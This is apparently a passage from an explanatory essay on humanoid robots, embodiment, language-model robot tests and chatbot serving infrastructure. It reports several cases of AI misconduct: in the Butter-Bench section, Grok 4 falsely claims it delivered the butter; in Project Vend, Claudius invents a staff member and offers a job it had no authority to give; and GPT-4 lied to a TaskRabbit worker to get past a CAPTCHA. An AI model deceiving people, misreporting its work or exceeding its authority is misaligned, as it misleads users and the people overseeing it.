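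Factories can often do without humanlike fingers as well. The two-fingered gripper, developed in the 1960s, is still the most common robot hand, and the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Brooks says that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work, but Hindustan Times reports that the best robot hands match or surpass human ones in dexterity, though not in sensitivity. Both could be right, since a dexterous hand may still wear out quickly. *Exit Stage Left* (The World of Chinese, 2026) describes Galbot's G1 working in a Beijing convenience store, where it can fetch drinks from a fridge and sausages from a warmer but struggles with a bag of crisps.

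### How many humanoids there are, and what they do

Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xataka, which cites the market research firm Counterpoint. More than 22,000 of them shipped in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Of those, Shanghai-based AgiBot shipped about 9,700 and Unitree more than 7,000 (Counterpoint Research, 2026). The table gives the firm's breakdown by use for that half-year, with approximate numbers calculated from a total of 22,000.

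| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

Entertainment probably leads because dancing is easier for a robot than packing a box. Developers train robots mostly in simulation, which works well for rehearsed movements of the robot's own body. Jim Fan, director of robotics at the chipmaker Nvidia, compares robots trained this way to a blind gymnast, who performs a routine impressively until an unexpected kerb gets in the way. The second-largest group includes robots like those in Liuzhou, which produce data that might make later robots useful.

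In the third quarter, most of the growth came from service work. AgiBot and the theme park operator Chimelong began putting more than 300 robots into a park in Zhuhai, China, to entertain and assist visitors. UBTech rose to third place, helped by a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions. Customers for these jobs are paying partly for a human appearance, so it hardly matters how the robots compare with wheeled machines or fixed arms.

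Factory use has not yet grown in the same way. Ethan Qi of Counterpoint, quoted by the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026), says that manufacturing and logistics are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and expects more visible growth in the first half of 2027. An earlier Counterpoint forecast gives some reason for caution about this. *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of installations in 2027, but the nearest equivalent share in the first half of 2026 was about 18%.

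Ordinary industrial robots far outnumber humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) report that factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and now operate five million. Only about 3,900 humanoids went to manufacturing and logistics in the first half of 2026. In 2025, factories installed that many ordinary robots in less than three days on average. The federation defines industrial robots as reprogrammable jointed or sliding arms that move along at least three axes, so its figures for them leave out most wheeled carriers. It counts those among the almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, about 117,000 of which were for transport and logistics.

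Counts of humanoids are much less settled. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipments, according to China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026), while Counterpoint counted 16,000 installations. Reuters cites an estimate of about 20,000 from Bank of America's research arm. A Chinese industry alliance reached roughly the same number for Chinese companies alone, according to CNMRA. Some of these firms count robots shipped from the factory, and others count robots installed at customers' sites. They may also differ in how many small manufacturers they track.

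They also disagree about what a humanoid is. AgiBot's G series has wheels, and Unitree has complained for months that its rival counts such machines together with walking ones. Xataka's *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado* (2026) explains that Unitree doesn't accept a robot on wheels as a humanoid, however human its head and torso look. Unitree claims to have built 18,000 two-legged robots in total, which would presumably put it ahead of AgiBot by that definition. The definition used here, like Counterpoint's, includes robots on wheels.

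Wheels can't explain every difference between the counts. TechNode (2026) reports about 19,100 shipments for the first half of 2026, about 2,900 fewer than Counterpoint. About 1,100 of that gap comes from Unitree, whose humanoids mostly walk. TechNode also reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, which seems to contradict Counterpoint, but the two may use different categories. Counterpoint's shares for everything except data and research add up to 70.3%, which would fit TechNode's figure if "commercial" includes paid performances.

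Shipments are also an imperfect measure of how useful the robots are, because governments buy many of them. Chinese state bodies spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. Chinese manufacturers accounted for more than 97% of shipments in the count TechNode reports, so these purchases affect the whole market.

### Tesla's Optimus

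Optimus is probably the best-known humanoid in the West, but Tesla has made few of them. In January 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would build 10,000 that year. A year later he spoke of several hundred, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026). Fortune (2026) cites Omdia's estimate that Tesla shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, while AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000.

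On 21 October 2026 Tesla announced that it had started producing its Optimus humanoid robot on a high-volume line in Fremont, California. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports that Musk wants to build 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, by the end of 2027. Tesla plans to start delivering the robot to other companies at the same time. iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026) notes that Tesla has not revealed how many it is making now. Given Musk's record of missed targets, the start of production is much better evidence of Tesla's progress than the 2027 target.

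Musk lists some of the same remaining problems as Brooks. He says the hands are still the hardest part of the design and the robot needs more work before it can handle open-ended tasks. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* describes a plan for 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise a wide range of tasks and produce training data. Practice can supply some of the information about force and contact that films of people lack. If Tesla carries out this plan, it will no longer rely on video alone, and Brooks's main objection will apply less.

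### Two humanoids in Ukraine

In war, as in factories, the argument for a human shape is that robots can then work in places built for people. The San Francisco company Foundation sent two Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine in February 2026. Levytska (2026), in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company*, reports that the robots were initially meant to support reconnaissance at the front, and that the model can handle weapons from pistols to M-16 rifles. Foundation's co-founder Mike LeBlanc argues that humanoids can carry supplies and scout in places that drones cannot reach, such as bunkers.

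In Defense Mirror's *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline*, LeBlanc also suggests that a robot with a heat signature like a person's could confuse the enemy. The android in *The Terminator* looks human for a similar reason. Confusing an enemy is one of the few practical jobs outside entertainment and service work in which resembling a person would itself be useful.

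RBC-Ukraine's *Роботи вже воюють в Україні* reports that in the trials, Foundation's MK-1 robots mainly carried ammunition and food to positions under fire. The company's managers considered this a success, but the MK-1 could carry only 20 kilograms, about a quarter of its own weight. It lacked proper protection against water, which rules out much work in trenches or rain, and its battery was too weak for long operations. Soldiers and engineers also worried that an enemy could jam or fake its control signals, or capture a robot and learn from its technology. Field use showed that such robots need stronger joints and must be able to get up by themselves after a fall.

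Foundation has since presented a successor, the Phantom MK2. It can carry up to 91 kilograms and is protected against rain and dust, and the company says its parts cost half as much. RBC-Ukraine's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) describes these changes as a partial solution to the earlier problems. Foundation also says a new control system can learn a task from as few as 60 human demonstrations. The company plans to begin early production at the start of 2027, but in late October 2026 it ran short of cash and paid its staff late. Its earlier plan to build up to 50,000 humanoids by the end of 2027 now looks very unlikely.

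Ground robots of other shapes already do this work on a large scale. Ukrainian forces used them in more than 7,000 operations in January 2026, according to official data in eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* (2026). Most of these operations delivered ammunition, food and other supplies. In *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, Amir (2026) expects cost and technical limits to keep favouring simpler wheeled machines.

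Aircraft are even more numerous. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2025 that it had bought more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. The typical robot at war is one of these drones, a small frame with four rotors that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The drones can fly over mud, mines and trenches, and they are cheap enough to use once.

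### Why weapons rules ignore appearance

Foundation says it supports military uses as long as a human makes the final decision to use force. It has not ruled out an armed version if the US military asks for one. Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026) reports that Phantoms may be able to use weapons from 2027. An armed humanoid would look like a killer robot from films, but its shape would not determine how the main proposed rules on autonomous weapons applied to it.

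The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. This definition doesn't mention a humanlike body, and neither does a similar one that governments have discussed in UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks took place in an expert group whose mandate ran up to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. In 2021 the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restricting the rest.

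An air-defence gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself once its crew has switched it on could therefore be an autonomous weapon, even though it looks like any other gun. A Phantom would not be one if it fired only when a distant soldier chose the target and gave the command. If software let it choose whom to shoot, it would become an autonomous weapon without looking any different.

Jamming makes the distinction harder to maintain. An enemy who blocks the radio link also cuts off the person who is supposed to decide, so armies have a reason to let the machine continue alone. Some drones already do this for the last part of the flight. The pilot picks a target, and software steers the drone towards it even if the signal disappears. But if the target moves behind cover and the software switches to a different vehicle, nobody has approved the new target.

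## Tests of language models controlling robots and running a shop

Makers of humanoids copy the human body for practical reasons, such as letting the robots climb stairs and learn from films of people. Some philosophers and roboticists have made a much stronger claim, that a machine without a body could never be intelligent. If they are right, a superintelligence will need sensors and moving parts, whatever shape they take, and an AI that is only software will always be limited.

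### Does intelligence need a body?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers at the time hoped to write down common sense as a long list of facts and rules. Dreyfus replied that most of what people know about a chair, for example, is know-how rather than facts, such as how to sit on it and when to offer it to somebody else. Chairs also make sense to people partly because their knees bend and their legs get tired. A programmer could add rules for all this, but would then need more rules to decide which of them matter in a given situation, and so on.

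Rodney Brooks came to a similar view by building machines. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he pointed out that moving and sensing took most of evolutionary history to develop, while language and expert knowledge appeared very late. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can get around. His six-legged robot Genghis climbed over obstacles without a map or central plan, using many small routines that reacted directly to its sensors.

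The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, later writers on what is now called embodied cognition, extended the argument to abstract ideas. They argued that people understand these through bodily experience, which is why we "grasp" a point and prices "rise". There is also evidence from animals. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for sessions in a kind of carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, pulling the other round in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that had walked later judged depth normally.

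These arguments support at least three different claims: that nothing can think without a body, that a system can learn common sense only by moving and sensing, and that skilled movement takes practice with a body. The last claim is the most modest, and it is the only one that the evidence from the kittens supports.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), Chalmers argues against the claim that thinking requires senses. He asks us to imagine a "pure thinker", a being with no senses that can still do arithmetic, follow a proof and reflect on its own existence. If such a being is possible, a language model's lack of senses doesn't show that it can't think. Chalmers accepts that senses could still make a system more capable. The argument's weakness is that nobody has met a pure thinker, and being able to imagine one may be poor evidence that one is possible.

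Recent mathematics provides better evidence. In 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely on its own over 11 days. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but his proof relies on a lot of other mathematics, and a program can check it only if somebody spells out every step. A team of mathematicians had started the same job in 2024 with funding for five years. The checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so Claude could not have succeeded just by sounding like a mathematician.

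This refutes the claim that a system needs its own body to reason at a high level. A defender of the claim can reply that Claude got its grounding from people who had bodies, by learning from their writing and photographs. That may be true, but it makes the claim much weaker, because a superintelligence could learn from the same material.

The result is less damaging to Dreyfus, who always thought computers would handle formal subjects better than everyday situations. Ordinary conversation is harder to reconcile with his view, since language models now discuss chairs, manners and tiredness sensibly without having bodies. But this doesn't show that they could carry a chair upstairs, so his claim about skilled movement has not been refuted. The way to test it is to have a language model control a robot.

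### A robot that had to pass the butter

Many robots, like Google DeepMind's, now use one model to decide what to do next and another, here called a motor model, to produce the movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) aims to test only the first kind of model. It comes from Andon Labs, a company that gives AI agents real jobs to see how they cope. The robot was a small wheeled platform with a camera and a tray but no arms, so it needed no motor model. A language model steered it with commands such as drive forward, turn, take a photo or go to a point on a map. The language model could also exchange messages with people in the office.

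The researchers ran six language models on six tasks, five times each. For comparison, three people who had not seen the rooms or the tasks beforehand steered the same robot from a web page with the same commands. The table gives the share of successful attempts; the averages in the third column are calculated from the individual scores.

| Task | Best model | Average of six models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
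| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms the pickup | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in stages of at most four metres | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Overall, the people scored 95% and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40%. A version of Gemini that Google had trained further for robots scored 27%.

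The worst results had little to do with driving. When the user had left the marked desk, none of the models noticed and asked where the person was. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and returned to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score for planning a route, reaching the kitchen in three attempts out of five, but Sharrock and colleagues put this down to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line through the walls, and after enough failures the robot sometimes drifted round the corner.

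The test included only five attempts per task, all in one building. One of the three people also failed to wait for confirmation, so the messages may have been confusing. All six models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

While the researchers were setting up the test, the charging dock failed and the robot's battery began to run down. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, responded to repeated orders to dock with pages of mock error messages, a therapy session for the robot and a musical about docking. It also produced HAL's line from *2001*, "I'm afraid I can't do that, Dave". The researchers could not reproduce this response with newer models. It is an example of a model continuing a story it learned from people, and it is not evidence that the robot was afraid.

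### Two teams and a robot dog

Before a model can control an unfamiliar robot, someone has to connect the two. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much a model could help with this. In August 2025, eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, split at random into two teams of four, one with access to Claude and the other with only the internet. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own software, and finally without any human steering.

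The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot. The other team believed some incorrect information it found online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Even with Claude's help, the first team made a simple mistake when it told the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds. The other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot.

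The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so it was too small to measure Claude's effect precisely. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it probably slowed the second team more than it would have slowed other people.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) then tested Claude Opus 4.7 without a human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the opening instruction and approved commands, and Claude did the rest. On the four programming tasks that both human teams had finished, Claude took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three runs, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the other team. Less than a year earlier, Opus 4.1 could not even connect to the robot by itself.

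But Claude still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball roughly towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. The human teams had also failed to program this, although with some practice they could do it by steering the robot by hand, adjusting each nudge after watching where the ball rolled. A researcher with more robotics experience did manage to program it. So the enormous gain in speed came from reading documentation and writing code, which language models were already good at, while control of a rolling ball improved much less.

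### Why the connection to the robot matters

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at this difference by connecting models from several companies to robots in different ways. A model could choose every movement itself, write a program to choose them, train a new controller, or supervise an existing one. Most of the tests used simulated robots.

When models had to choose each movement of a robot arm, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. The newer models often reached and touched the right object before failing. Controlling legs was harder, and no model ever got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the model computed. Balancing in real time would take about 83 commands per second, but the models produced one every few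 seconds.

A language model supervising a motor model did far better than a language model working alone, but on familiar tasks the motor model did even better without supervision. The language models kept overruling it when it was right. On three new tasks that the motor model always failed by itself, the strongest language models could sometimes help it succeed.

The models did poorly partly because they lacked information about where things were. The researchers gave them a marker they could move over the camera image to get the name and distance of whatever was under it. This raised the success rate of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ten arm tasks from 6% to 32%. A simple compass also helped with the walking robots, but several more elaborate pictures of the scene did not. Grok 4.1 Fast, controlling a real robot dog, detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the dog charging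 at the door until somebody stopped it. No model got the dog all the way around the office corridors.

In *Show-Harness*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to robots by giving it a small vocabulary of steps, such as moving the hand a little to the left or closing the gripper. A separate program converts each step into movements for a particular robot and blocks any movement that would go outside a safe area. To use a different robot, engineers write a new converter and leave the model unchanged.

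### What GPT-6 Astra can and can't do with a body

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised the scores sharply in the autumn of 2026. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests on 12 sets of simulated tasks and on eight real robots. In the simulations, Astra first studied recordings of successful attempts and wrote notes and small programs, and it could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. Under these conditions, it succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on several sets. It beat the best published result on most of the 12 even without the extra steps.

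Astra is a general-purpose model that nobody had trained for these robots. That counts against the view that a system must learn physical tasks through long practice with its own body. However, the recordings came from working robots, so here too Astra relied on experience it had not gathered itself. It was also very slow. On one set of household tasks that it nearly always completed, each attempt took almost an hour and cost about a dollar.

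Astra had neither advantage in the tests on real robots. It had no recordings, only people's written descriptions of the equipment, and time mattered because motors overheat and a dropped object stays where it fell. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts, folded cloth with one of the arms in two of four, and steered a wheeled robot to its target in nine of 23. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, which were spread across three different robots. With a pair of five-fingered hands, it failed all three attempts to grasp something, then succeeded in all three after people wrote grasping routines for it.

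One of the successes is evidence that physical cleverness doesn't have to come from imitating bodies. Astra was using a two-armed robot to put a flower into a vase, and the camera on the arm holding the flower didn't show the vase's opening. Astra moved the other arm until its camera had a clear view, then inserted the flower. Human operators rarely do this when they record demonstrations, because they can see the table directly, so a robot that only copied them would be unlikely to have learned it.

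The same researchers also built a simulated flat in which time keeps passing while the model computes. Astra watched an egg in a pan and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but it did so about 90 seconds too late and the egg burned. In another run, it left the fridge open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. These single episodes don't show how often such failures happen, but they illustrate a weakness that doesn't appear in most simulations, because those pause while the model computes.

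Combining Astra with a motor model worked better than using either alone on RoboDojo, a difficult set of simulated tasks for robot arms. A successor to π0 succeeded in 7% of attempts by itself, and Astra in 16%. When Astra reviewed the motor model's proposals four movements at a time, they succeeded in 26%. This rose to 54% when Astra also had recordings to study, but it then had to process about seven times as much text and imagery. Berman and colleagues had found that supervision made a motor model worse, but theirs was already good at its tasks, which left a supervisor less to correct.

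The robot maker Galbot came to a similar conclusion in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Astra followed 92% of spoken-style route instructions through simulated buildings, but struggled to coordinate the fingers of a hand around an object. It beat the comparison methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks, using controllers that engineers had already trained to keep the robot upright.

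Google DeepMind has focused more on the motor model. Its earlier robot models moved only a humanoid's upper body, but the one Parada describes also controls the legs and fingers. It can tie knots and seal a plastic bag with a hand that has 22 separately controlled movements. Parada gives no success rates and says the robots still need to move faster.

The modest version of the embodiment thesis holds up reasonably well for now, because the systems that handle objects best rely on practice by a real or simulated robot. But each robot doesn't have to practise for itself, as a person does, because engineers can copy a trained controller to every robot of the same type. A superintelligence might therefore need only to download a trained controller to operate robots skilfully.

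### A shop that depended on human hands

An AI can also get physical work done by asking people to do it. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was little more than a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the model that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

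The model, which everyone called Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices, write emails and chat with customers. It couldn't physically handle the goods, so it emailed Andon Labs when the shelves needed filling, and their staff came to the office and did it for an hourly fee. The staff also secretly acted as the wholesaler.

Claudius was good at finding unusual products. When somebody asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It also started taking advance orders after a customer suggested the idea. But Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business, because Claudius made too many mistakes.

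Most of Claudius's mistakes were poor business decisions. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It gave discounts to anyone who argued for them. After an employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal with no obvious use in an office, it stocked up on the cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Particle.news lists several of these failures among the reasons the shop lost value.

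On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it was a language model, it sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security staff. It eventually claimed that somebody had altered it as an April Fool's joke, but nobody had. Of the four kinds of form, Claudius had a humanlike persona, and it briefly wrote as if its means of acting were humanlike too. The physical work continued because it did not depend on Claudius having a body.

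### Later rounds and other shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that these were Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and that the business expanded to New York and London and finally made money. MarketNews' *Project Vend* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's account, says that weekly losses largely disappeared as the phase went on.

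Better models were only part of the reason for the shop's improvement. In its second phase, *Project Vend* also gave Claudius customer records, a view of its stock and two AI colleagues. One designed merchandise, and the other, named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. Anthropic thought that routine procedures, such as making Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more than the chief executive did. Seymour Cash was supposed to keep Claudius from giving money away, but approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused.

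Claudius was still easy to lead into mistakes. It was ready to agree to a contract that fixed the price of a large quantity of onions months in advance, until somebody mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, it offered an employee a job as the shop's security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire and the pay was well below California's minimum wage.

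The progress proved fragile with less friendly customers. In late 2025 Andon Labs installed a similar machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. Reporters talked it into cutting its prices to zero, and it ordered a PlayStation and a live fish. When an AI chief executive tried to restore order, the reporters used forged board documents to overrule it. The shop lost hundreds of dollars. Anthropic's staff had teased Claudius too, but journalists trying to break the system are probably closer to what a business on the open internet would face.

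In 2026 Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. Andon Labs remained the legal employer, so the project only tested whether an agent could manage staff with human backing.

### Agents that hire strangers

An earlier test than these shops also involved an AI hiring a stranger. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside testers had it try to get past a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, who asked whether it was a robot. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The testers had helped at several steps, so the episode is weak evidence of what the model could have done alone. It is better evidence about the worker, who accepted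 a false answer despite suspecting a robot.

By February 2026, AI agents could hire people through a website called RentAHuman. People list their skills, location and hourly rate, and agents book them through a software connection for jobs such as collecting a parcel or attending an event. Large numbers of people signed up, but there was much less work on offer. A *Wired* reporter who tried it found mostly publicity stunts for AI companies. A person had presumably set up most of those agents and decided what they should ask for, so it is hard to say whether the agents or the people behind them were doing the hiring.

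The robot experiments and the shops test different abilities. A model that steers an arm has to move it precisely, or the plug won't go into the socket. Claudius didn't need to know how to pick up a can, because people did the restocking and could correct a vague or foolish instruction without mentioning it. It had to set a sensible price, describe a job, check that somebody had done it, and recognise when a customer was lying. Butter-Bench is more like the shop tests than its use of a wheeled robot suggests, since the models' worst failures there were leaving too early and not noticing that a person had gone.

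A low score on a robot test is therefore a poor measure of how much physical work an AI could get done. Astra failed to insert a plug in 11 attempts, but an agent that could pay a person and explain which socket to use could get almost any adult to do it in a few seconds. The agent would then depend on someone who could misunderstand, ask for more money, refuse, or tell somebody else about the job.

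## Where a chatbot is when many machines run it

Claudius's shop had a fridge and a tablet in the office, but the model that ran the shop was in a data centre, a building full of processors with the power supply and cooling they need. Most chatbots also run in data centres. Engineers can say what each processor is doing, but a single reply may need dozens of them, and each is also working on many other people's conversations.

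### What happens to a message

Suppose someone chatting with an assistant about housework asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. The app sends the question to the company's servers, along with the earlier conversation and usually some instructions from the company that the user never sees. Software there splits the text into *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones.

A program called a router or load balancer decides which machines will process a message. The next message in the same conversation may go to different machines. Beckmann and Butlin repeat an example from Chalmers in which machines in New York handle one step of a conversation, machines in Texas the next and machines in California the third.

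Many large services use separate groups of processors for reading and writing, so the router has to choose one processor for each task (*ELDR*, 2026). The processors are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first developed for computer graphics that can do huge numbers of multiplications at once.

In the reading phase, called *prefill*, the GPUs can handle all the tokens in parallel because the whole text already exists. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the one below. For every token, each layer produces a "key", which works like a label, and a "value", which holds the information. The GPUs store these in the *KV cache*, roughly the model's working notes on the conversation.

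The writing phase, called *decode*, has to produce one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. The model uses the cache to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the simplest arrangement, a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 passes through the network.

On each pass, the GPUs must fetch weights from memory, and for a single user the fetching takes much longer than the multiplications. It is more efficient to fetch the weights once and use them for many requests together, which engineers call *batching*. According to *InfiniLoRA* (2026), a GPU needs tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests to work efficiently in the writing phase, while one request can keep a GPU busy in the reading phase. The advice about red wine may therefore share each pass with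 a tax question and somebody's homework, although the conversations don't mix.

When the reply is finished, the GPUs are used for other work, and nothing runs for this user until the next message. The service may save the KV cache on a disk to avoid processing the same text again. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek received 608 billion tokens in 24 hours in early 2025, and 56% were already in its disk cache.

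### A worked example

Companies that keep their weights secret rarely publish such details, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them. *ISER-MoE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its GB300 processors. This was a test, not a public service, but it separated reading from writing in the same way.

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and a design known as a *mixture of experts*. Each of its 61 layers contains 384 small networks called experts. For each token, a layer uses only six of them, plus one that processes every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, as a result, only 49 billion weights, or about 3%, are active for each token. Despite the name, an expert is just part of a layer and couldn't answer a question by itself.

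All the experts have to be in memory because the next token may need different ones. Each takes up 37.16 megabytes. The other values in the table are calculated from the test figures.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the model | 61 × 384 | 23,424 |
| Memory for one set of experts | 23,424 × 37.16 MB | about 870 GB |
| Processors | 5 groups of 8 for reading, 1 group of 16 for writing | 56 |
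| Complete copies of the model | 5 + 1 | 6 |
| Experts' memory on each reading processor | 870 GB ÷ 8 | about 109 GB |
| Experts' memory on each writing processor | 870 GB ÷ 16 | about 54 GB |
| Requests per writing processor | 2,626 ÷ 16 | up to about 164 |

The experts make up nearly all of the weights, and the rest of the network needs some more memory. Every group must hold a complete copy of the model (*ExpertPlex*, 2026), so one copy read each question and another wrote the answer. The last row is an upper limit because some of the 2,626 requests in progress would still have been in the reading phase.

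No processor in a group holds the whole model. When a layer has picked six experts for a token, the system sends the token's data to the processors that hold them and collects the results. Peng and colleagues found that the work is uneven, with the four busiest experts in a layer receiving about 13% of the assignments, compared with 1% if the model had used all 384 equally. Since every processor has to wait for the busiest one, the Nvidia team copied busy experts onto other processors while the layer was running. In the reading phase, this let the system process 17.4% more text per second on a set of maths problems. The copying also moves parts of the model around inside the rack many times during a single request.

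Engineers choose how many processors share a copy. DeepSeek's earlier V3 model has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. The default set-up in vLLM's *DeepSeek V3*, a guide for a widely used serving program, puts it on eight processors. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system with 96, and *ExpertPlex* mentions a unit with 32 for reading and 320 for writing. Spreading a copy across more processors leaves more memory on each for people's conversations, but one fault can then interrupt more of those conversations.

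DeepSeek's public service wrote 168 billion tokens in the same 24 hours. It wrote each reply at 20 to 22 tokens per second, so it had roughly 90,000 replies in progress at an average moment. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* puts the output of one eight-processor machine at 14,800 tokens per second, so each machine was writing about 700 replies at once.

### What the user is talking to

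In the Nvidia test, one could count a single model, six running copies of it or 2,626 instances. If every request went to the model's default assistant, one could also count a single persona. Philosophers disagree about which of these, if any, a user is talking to.

Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who believe that a new being has emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. They often give it a name. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes a passage in which it is called "Aura". Chalmers uses the term *quasi-belief* for whatever a system seems to believe, judging only by its behaviour. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain layout. But the term lets him ask which thing has the quasi-beliefs that Aura expresses without first assuming that Aura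 has a mind.

Chalmers rules out the model because it is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation, and because its behavior varies so much across conversations that no coherent set of beliefs fits it. He rules out the hardware because a conversation can move between machines and each machine serves many conversations. The Nvidia test makes the hardware even less likely, because in that test a conversation changes processors between the question and the answer.

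Chalmers settles on what he calls a thread, a series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation's history from the one before. He chooses this over the remaining option, the virtual instance, which isn't tied to any one machine, because some services switch models partway through a conversation and the user may not notice. A service might switch from a fast model to a slower one that reasons at length, for example.

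Something can be real without being in one place. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* borrows an example from Chalmers, the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers around the world maintain the cart, and no single machine is the cart, but it is real enough for people to put things in it and pay for them. A thread could be real in the same way, though the comparison doesn't show that a thread can take part in a conversation.

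The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting partner a chatbot user seems to talk to is an illusion. Memories, beliefs and character connect a person today with the same person yesterday. Birch argues that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one pass through a chatbot's network with the next, which is far too little to make a lasting partner. If anything in the system were conscious, he thinks the only plausible candidates would be a single pass or the physical hardware running the model.

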